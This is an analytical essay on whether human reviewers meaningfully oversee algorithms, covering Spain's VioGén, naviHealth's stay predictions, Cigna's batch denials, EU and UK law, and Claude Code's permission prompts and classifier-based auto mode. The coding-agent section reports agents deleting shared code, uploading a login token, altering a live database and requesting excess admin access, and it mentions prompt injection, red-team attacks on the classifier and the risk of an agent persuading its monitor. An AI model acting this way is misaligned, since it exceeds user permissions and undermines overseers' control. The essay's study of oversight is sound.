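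Many accounts say that police keep the rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) traces the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data and could not check the figure. Its report gives the 95% both as the share of ratings left unaltered and as the share of officers who chose not to alter the rating. If every officer changed one rating in twenty, the first share would be 95% and the second would be zero. AlgorithmWatch reports the 2014 finding as a share of cases, which is the more natural reading.

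Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure could be a newer count or the old one repeated.

Officers could raise the rating but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) both describe the power to raise it by hand. The restriction is sensible, since a wrongly lowered rating could lead to a death, but it means that every case an officer thought was rated too high counts as agreement with the system.

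Haste alone is unlikely to explain the 95%, because each report takes at least a couple of hours. A lack of training may explain it better. The 2004 law behind VioGén called for teams with psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but Spain cut these teams sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of the two national police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, far fewer than one per station. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the rating less when they have more work.

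Prosecutors and judges also see the rating, so a low one can influence them as well as the police. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported her husband and had recordings of his threats. The rating was low, and a judge who relied partly on it refused her request to stop him from seeing their two daughters, whom he killed seven months later.

In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to the Star. Whether this counts against the ratings depends on how common those two ratings are. If 80% of all assessed women received them, the women who were killed would have been rated higher than average. A more direct measure, from the same article, is that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. None of these figures measures how well officers review the ratings,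 since nobody knows how often an officer had information that should have led to a higher rating.

Spain revised the system in March 2019, five years after the study that produced the 95% figure. The new version added a second calculation, of the risk that the man would kill, which could automatically raise the rating. The number of extreme ratings rose and the number of high ones almost doubled. The software now made some of the upward corrections that officers had been expected to make. According to the psychologist in charge of VioGén, the second calculation came from a four-year study of factors associated with killings. That account suggests the system adapted to outcomes rather than to officers' overrides. Spain has since introduced VioGén 2, which drops the lowest rating, so every woman who reports violence is rated at low risk or higher.

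### Why the two figures are not comparable

Allegheny's 66% and VioGén's 95% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that American social workers think for themselves more than Spanish police do. An override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

Allegheny's figure covers only cases at the top of the scale, where the tool recommended the most intrusive response, while VioGén's covers every rating. Screeners could also turn down an investigation, whereas officers could only raise a rating. For example, if officers believed that 5% of ratings were too low and 10% were too high, they would keep 95% of ratings if they could only raise them, and 85% if they could also lower them.

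Overriding also has opposite effects on workload. In Allegheny it takes some paperwork but avoids an investigation, while in Spain it commits the police to more protection. Spanish officers also fill in the form themselves, so an officer who is worried about a woman may mark a doubtful item as present, which raises the rating without an override.

Even within Allegheny, the share of flagged cases that staff declined to investigate depends on the method. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34% of flagged reports. Cheng and colleagues put it at 21% of flagged children, but they used recalculated scores and the data that the county later corrected. Allegheny is better evidence of effective oversight than VioGén because the scoring fault allowed researchers to compare decisions on right and wrong scores, a test VioGén has not had.

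### Professionals and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on a kind of error that is harder to see. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with an AI designed to be fair, and others with one that discriminated by gender.

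The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

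These were experimental decisions with no real applicants, and people might take more care when someone's job is at stake. But more care might not be enough, because discrimination often can't be seen in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends loans for 70% of men and 60% of equally qualified women. A bank officer who handles ten women's applications a day would see about six recommendations instead of seven, which is well within ordinary variation. A statistician would need about 350 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

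This is a task for the systemic layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues give the fairness of decisions across groups as an example of something to monitor over many cases rather than one at a time. The Allegheny workers are a partial exception, because they narrowed a racial gap case by case. They did this by discounting particular records that they knew about and thought misleading. The experiment's participants had no comparable reason to doubt any single recommendation.

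### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. It mainly governs providers, the organisations that develop these systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

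Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it mentions by name. This is a modest demand, and a provider could satisfy the wording with a warning and a training module. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase over-reliance, while making people answerable for their decisions reduced it. Article 14 does not limit time pressure, so an employer could still give a trained reviewer twelve seconds per case.

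Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could read "support" as including enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Article 14 goes further for most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. It requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

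These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### SCHUFA and the British test

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. These duties don't apply if a person makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to involve one.

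The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

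The ruling's test is how much the score influences the decision, but the Court did not say how much independent judgment would be enough or how long it should take.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a similar idea. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided that the people affected can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

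| Rule | Time and workload | Authority to change the outcome | Is a person's presence enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No limits, only "necessary support" | Required | No, the person must also be competent and trained |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not addressed | Not defined | No, if the decision draws strongly on the score |
| UK test | Not specified | Not specified in the Act | No, the involvement must be meaningful |

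All three require more than a person's presence, but none limits how many cases a person may review in an hour. A court could treat a twelve-second review as evidence that the involvement wasn't meaningful, but only after someone had complained and obtained the records. One advantage of the AI Act is that its duties depend mainly on what the system is used for, so an employer generally can't avoid them by adding a reviewer.

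Eticas points out that a 2015 Spanish administrative law requires arrangements for supervising and auditing automated government decisions, but only when no human takes part. A police officer confirms each VioGén rating, so the requirement does not apply, even if the officer almost never changes the rating. Eticas argues that a system with so much influence should have to undergo independent audits anyway.

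### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022) generalized this kind of worry in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examining 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful.

The argument has two steps. First, the available evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms as these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and introduce their own biases. Second, the policies therefore make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official instead of on those who built or bought the tool.

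In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* offers some support for the second step. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI decisions when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human improves the decisions. Patients may trust an AI diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor could not have found an error in it.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies rather than removing the human overseer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

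One reply is that the first step is too pessimistic. The Allegheny staff did protect families from wrong scores, which full automation would have applied unchecked. Oversight can work when reviewers have independent information, time to use it, experience of the task and the power to disagree. Gaube and colleagues include similar conditions in their definition of oversight, which requires assigned roles, training and a real ability to intervene. On this view, legislators should specify the conditions instead of giving up on human review. Reviewers can also protect against faults that nobody foresaw, which no study before adoption can test for.

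This reply is a convincing defence of human oversight but a weaker one of the present rules, because an agency could comply with most of them without providing the conditions that seem to have helped in Allegheny. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Green also wants evidence that a particular form of oversight works, so the remaining disagreement is about what should happen until that evidence exists. Waiting for proof has a downside for a tool like VioGén, where the alternative may be no risk assessment at all. An agency could get evidence sooner by testing whether its reviewers catch known errors in practice cases, where a missed error would harm nobody.

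## Insurance staff and the predicted length of a rehabilitation stay

Former employees of naviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation care for health insurers, say reviewers there had clinical training, access to the records and permission to disagree with an algorithm, but that disagreeing counted against them at work. Managers set a target for how closely the length of patients' stays should match the algorithm's prediction.

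Most of these patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which the US government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The insurer therefore saves money whenever a stay ends sooner. Nursing homes have had the opposite incentive, and for decades many kept patients longer than necessary.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, began using naviHealth in July 2019 and bought it in May 2020. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* notes that UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints four 2023 articles in which Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated naviHealth using internal documents and interviews. UnitedHealth's account appears in sworn statements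 filed with its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

### How a stay ends

The prediction comes from a program called nH Predict. After a patient arrives at a nursing home, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The program compares these with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates the length of stay.
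2. The coordinator uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case, and collects the nursing home's records.
3. At the review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director approves or denies further coverage. After a denial, the patient receives a notice that payment will stop.
5. The patient can appeal to an outside contractor that settles disputes for Medicare, and later to a judge.

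UnitedHealth Group states that coordinators may approve a longer stay themselves but may not deny one. Former coordinators, however, told Ross and Herman that they had to press for extensions and that most of their requests failed.

The two sides also disagree about what medical directors do with the prediction. UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on it. However, records obtained by Ross and Herman show a medical director citing it in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Two days before the denial, the director mentioned the program's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment stopped on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed payment for over three weeks of treatment.

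Walter's insurer was a different company, and the denial came in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The physician cited the prediction among other reasons, which doesn't prove that it determined the outcome. But the physician did use it to argue the case, so the prediction was less separate from the decision than UnitedHealth describes.

### The 1% target

The internal documents show that naviHealth tightened its target. In 2022 it expected coordinators to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 the limit became less than 1%. It restricted only overruns:

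allowed overrun = predicted days × target

One coordinator, who had 27 patients at the time, showed Ross and Herman the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The program had predicted a 17-day stay for him. For illustration, the table uses the same prediction for all 27 patients.

| | 3% target (2022) | 1% target (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One patient, 17 days predicted | 12 hours | 4 hours |
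| 27 such patients, 459 days predicted | 13.8 days | 4.6 days |

naviHealth added up the days across a coordinator's patients, so one patient could stay more than four hours past the prediction if others left sooner. But a single difficult case could use up the whole allowance. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient who was predicted to stay 13.2 days but needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Those extra 16 days equal the 1% allowance for 94 patients with 17-day predictions.

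The change from 3% to 1% may be smaller than it looks. The total in the 2023 document includes "short stays", which end early because the patient returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document doesn't mention them. If the older target left them out, including them would have made the new target easier to meet. A patient who goes back to hospital after three days of a predicted 17 frees 14 days for the coordinator's other patients. So a bad outcome could improve a coordinator's figures. As with pay by separate task in the mines, the measure left out burdens that fell on other people.

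A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look for the reasons. A 1% target could be a sensible check on the accuracy of predictions across the company, but it makes much less sense for one person. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of six days. A coordinator who gave all 27 patients exactly the time they needed would still have about a 44% chance of overrunning by more than 1%. Over a year, with about 580 patients, the chance would be 25%.

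The documents suggest that naviHealth applied the target to coordinators, not just at company level. One lists it among a coordinator's performance goals. Another, a presentation to a larger group, tracked coordinators against it month by month. They met it early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer.

A training document from soon after the 2020 takeover told coordinators how to answer a nurse who thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to say that the program had compared the patient with similar people whose conditions were equally severe, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says this was meant to draw out evidence from the nursing home, but the question still put the burden of proof on the person who had examined the patient.

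### What employees said about departing from the prediction

Former employees said that managers resisted attempts to keep a patient beyond the predicted date, and that employees who kept trying might have to explain whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. She blamed the late paperwork on the number of patients. The coordinator with 27 patients had recently been assigned 40 and said it was impossible to process every case properly.

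Lynch remembered a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them while sitting. Lynch did not think Medicare's rules clearly supported a longer stay for him, so not every conflict of this kind involved an improper denial.

Several employees thought the program was useful for understanding what patients would need. They objected to managers treating its predictions as dates to meet, rather than as a guide, after the takeover.

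Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and at least one had lost her job. Ross and Herman interviewed five for one article and three for another, from a company with thousands of clinicians, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences were. Internal messages from 2021 provide some support because they record complaints made at the time. Coordinators wrote that medical directors had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, despite clear recommendations to continue. A supervisor answered that one of the physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains medical directors to read the whole file.

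Winning an appeal might not help a patient for long. One former coordinator said that a supervisor told her to request new records immediately after a successful appeal so that the review could start again, and that another denial nearly always followed. NaviHealth replied that repeated denials can have good reasons, for instance when someone has since installed a wheelchair ramp at the patient's home. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes letters asking UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS how many patients received another notice after a successful appeal, and how soon. The answers, due by 28 July 2026, could test the coordinator's claim.

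### Can a target matter if physicians make every denial?

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It called the tool a guide for planning what help patients would need, and said medical directors base denials on Medicare's coverage criteria. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesperson described the predicted stays as "estimates only".

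Even if all of this is true, the target could still cause denials. If coordinators can approve more days by themselves, as UnitedHealth says, the number of denials depends largely on which cases they refer to a physician. Suppose a coordinator thinks that 40 patients need more time. Without a target, the coordinator approves 36 and refers four doubtful ones, and the medical director denies two. With a target, the coordinator refers 20, and the medical director denies ten. The target has added eight denials, even though a physician made every one.

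Automation bias is a poor explanation for what the former coordinators described, because they had often concluded that the prediction was wrong. They found that acting on that conclusion had bad consequences for them. Recording their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would not have prevented those consequences.

The target might also affect later predictions. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of a stay depends partly on family support, how accessible the patient's home is and what the patient can afford. If naviHealth adds recent stays to its database, the new data would include stays that ended early because of the target. Since the target limited overruns but not early departures, each round of data could make the next predictions a little shorter. Nothing public shows that naviHealth updates the program this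 way. If it does, the new data would not reflect coordinators' disagreements whenever a medical director overruled them.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

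The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Many people have repeated this as a "90% error rate", which the figures don't support. Of 1,000 denials, patients would have appealed two and won about 1.8 on average. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the other 998 could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. UnitedHealth could find out which by having independent physicians review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

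In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. It allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

In February 2026, UnitedHealth Group argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't issue denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota largely rejected this argument in its *Order* (2026) of 9 March. The company must hand over records from November 2017 onward on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. It must also produce documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the program to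 replace physicians' decisions, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the program. The court did not require the program's source code or underlying data.

The order mentions a Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denials more than doubled. *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) reports that the company refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These were refusals to approve care in advance, not decisions to end a stay. The company was also automating other parts of the process at the time, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the length-of-stay target.

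The case has moved slowly since March. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a whole class of patients, and set 6 December 2027 as the trial-ready date. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who say that members overpaid for their insurance, argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company should have raised this defence long ago.

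By late September 2026, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects the new documents to remain private, so they may not settle the question for the public.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

At Cigna, another large insurer, the problem was volume. Its PxDx system compared treatment codes with patients' diagnosis codes and flagged claims where the two did not match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches.

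ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim. According to Potter, the complaint in a lawsuit against Cigna gives a similar pace of about one claim a second.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. This is an important difference from nH Predict, where a denial can mean leaving a nursing home. However, patients whose claims are rejected after treatment may still have to pay the bill.

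Cigna's defence is a better argument for automation than for the doctors' role. A doctor's signature adds nothing if comparing two codes is enough to reject a claim. But if some mismatched claims should be paid because of something in the patient's record, a doctor can't find that out in 1.2 seconds. Doctors may have spent longer on some claims, since 1.2 seconds is an average, but for every claim that got a full minute, about 59 others would have had to average a fifth of a second.

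More doctors would help at Cigna, but only if they opened the files. At naviHealth, more time would let a coordinator build a better case for keeping a patient in rehabilitation, but the extra days there would still count against the target. Some naviHealth coordinators seem to have been short of time as well as constrained by the target, since they also complained about the number of patients.

### What the rules reach

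Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, and have barred them from relying on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone; a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

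A denial issued only to meet a length-of-stay target would break these rules, but it would be hard to detect from the patient's file, which would contain a physician's decision and a reference to Medicare's criteria. The word "alone" also allows a prediction to influence a clinician who has formally considered everything else.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Any AI tool that insurers use in these reviews must take the patient's own history into account and may not base its determination solely on group data. That requirement addresses a weakness of predictions drawn from similar patients. But the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the law would probably not have helped the patients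 in the Lokken case. Cigna could also argue that SB 1120's rules for AI tools don't apply to a system that only matches codes.

Both sets of rules specify who must decide and what they must consider. Like the European rules on oversight, neither limits how many cases a reviewer may handle. They also don't expressly forbid employers from judging reviewers by how closely their cases follow a prediction. A court might well conclude that 1.2 seconds is too short for an individual review, but it would have to infer this from a general requirement.

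The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations came closer to the problem at naviHealth when it warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, even when insurers use the algorithm only to approve care. Medicare Advantage insurers must already have committees that review their policies for approving and denying care, and the subcommittee recommended expanding the rules for these committees to prevent software from having undue influence on reviewers. To prevent that influence, a committee would need to see staff performance goals as well as patients' files, because the 1% target at naviHealth appeared in the goals.

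## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents can usually reject an action with one click, without explaining themselves to a manager. They also know what the agent should be doing because they set the task. This puts them in a better position to disagree with the machine than naviHealth's coordinators. However, an agent may ask for their approval dozens or even hundreds of times a day.

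### Why a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent combines a language model with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. If a user asks it to fix a bug in a website's login page, the model chooses a first action, such as opening a file. The software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the agent finishes.

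Many of these actions are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. They can run tests or install software, but they can also delete a folder or send a password to another machine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects may leave no trace in the finished code. Someone who reads every line of the login fix could still miss that the agent deleted a database while making it.

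Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. The user was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent could not continue without an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that agents inside the company had deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager, meaning they tried to do the task but went beyond what the user wanted. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

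### Commands approved, plans rejected

Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many click without reading. It calls this approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when few commands are dangerous. Anthropic had put the rate at 93% in March, and the increase could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing better commands.

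Users' settings show that many chose not to be asked about at least some actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands through without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, though some of these users may have been working on a disposable machine where mistakes did not matter.

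Users treat plans very differently from single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Anthropic says that it introduced plan review because users tune out repeated prompts, and that users most want to exercise judgment on the overall strategy. A plan also shows the whole task rather than a single command, much as the composite mining teams dealt with a full cycle instead of one job in it.

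However, users may reject a plan without finding a mistake in it. They may prefer a different software library, or only realise what they want after reading a proposal they dislike. Suppose 10 of 100 plans contain a serious error and users reject 39. The rejected plans could include all ten bad ones, but if users reject plans purely on taste, they would include only about four. Planting errors in plans and counting how many of those plans users reject would show which is closer to the truth. The 39% rejection rate does show that people read plans and change what the agent does next.

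### One dangerous command

Anthropic has reported something close to a seeded-error test for commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

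The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases where only the testers rejected the command or only the classifier blocked it. The other figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
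| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Running a command only if both the person and the classifier allowed it would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Perhaps the commands it classified as harmless also looked harmless to people.

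Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, and the prevalence effect may have contributed, because each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

But the decline is good evidence of fatigue only if each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point, and Anthropic does not say whether this was so. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of the late cases. Suppose that careful testers catch 21% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 5%, however many prompts they have already seen. If careful testers handled three-quarters of the early cases and hurried testers handled all of the late ones, detection would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone getting tired.

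### Would people do better on their own code?

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the code, because they were working in an environment built for the study and a bad command could not have harmed them. Developers protecting their own projects might catch far more than 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Wu and colleagues' survey provides some evidence about real projects. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with commands.

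Higher stakes did not seem to make developers more careful either. The third or so who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than the others did. Similarly, 70% of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, though they suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

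These answers are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar command can be sensible, so the survey can't show how many dangerous commands developers miss. But the results make it less likely that the testers approved so much only because the code was not theirs.

### How good is the classifier?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent. It reports that teams and companies using automatic approval complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, and a classifier may do worse on commands whose danger is less obvious.

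The classifier did somewhat worse on real actions. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user would have an advantage here, because they know what they meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation from April 2026 that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

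The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the March tests, so it did not achieve its high detection rate by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

Even a classifier that caught only half of the dangerous commands would catch more than three times as many as the testers did. The doubts about Anthropic's figures therefore affect how much better the classifier is more than whether it is better, at least compared with people about as attentive as the testers. A developer who catches 95% of dangerous commands would do better than the classifier, letting through five out of 100, compared with 11 for the classifier at the rate measured in the experiment.

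Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Because these figures cover only flagged sessions, automatic approval would have produced more such harm per session overall if the safety systems flagged automatic sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

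### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has introduced a similar mode and reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to an interruption.

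When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

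The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. This partly protects against the problem Mitchell and colleagues described, in which tired people approve whatever reads fluently. But users still read the agent's plans and summaries, where fluent writing can influence them.

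Whether the change removes a safeguard depends on what the user was doing before. Someone who had turned off the prompts gains a check, and someone who approved everything unread probably does too. For people who approve every action carefully, Anthropic itself called the change "arguably a regression".

The amount of work that people give the agent matters as well:

harmful actions = dangerous actions attempted × share missed

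The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so an agent overseen by the classifier would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much harm. But one purpose of auto mode is to let agents work for hours without stopping, so users may assign longer and more ambitious tasks, which would offset some of the gain in safety.

In one sense, Anthropic adapted its product to its users. They had shown that they did not want to answer so many questions, so the company stopped asking most of them. But users' approvals did little to make the agent's commands safer, since they mainly showed Anthropic that users were exercising little judgment. Careful rejections did help in one way, because the 52 actions in the March test included some that employees had denied. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with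 synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If users now see few commands, they will reject few, and Anthropic will have to rely more on tests like these to find the classifier's mistakes.

### Judging the plan and the finished code

Auto mode leaves people to review plans, finished code and cases where the classifier keeps blocking the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers did much of this work before auto mode existed. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom also worked there.

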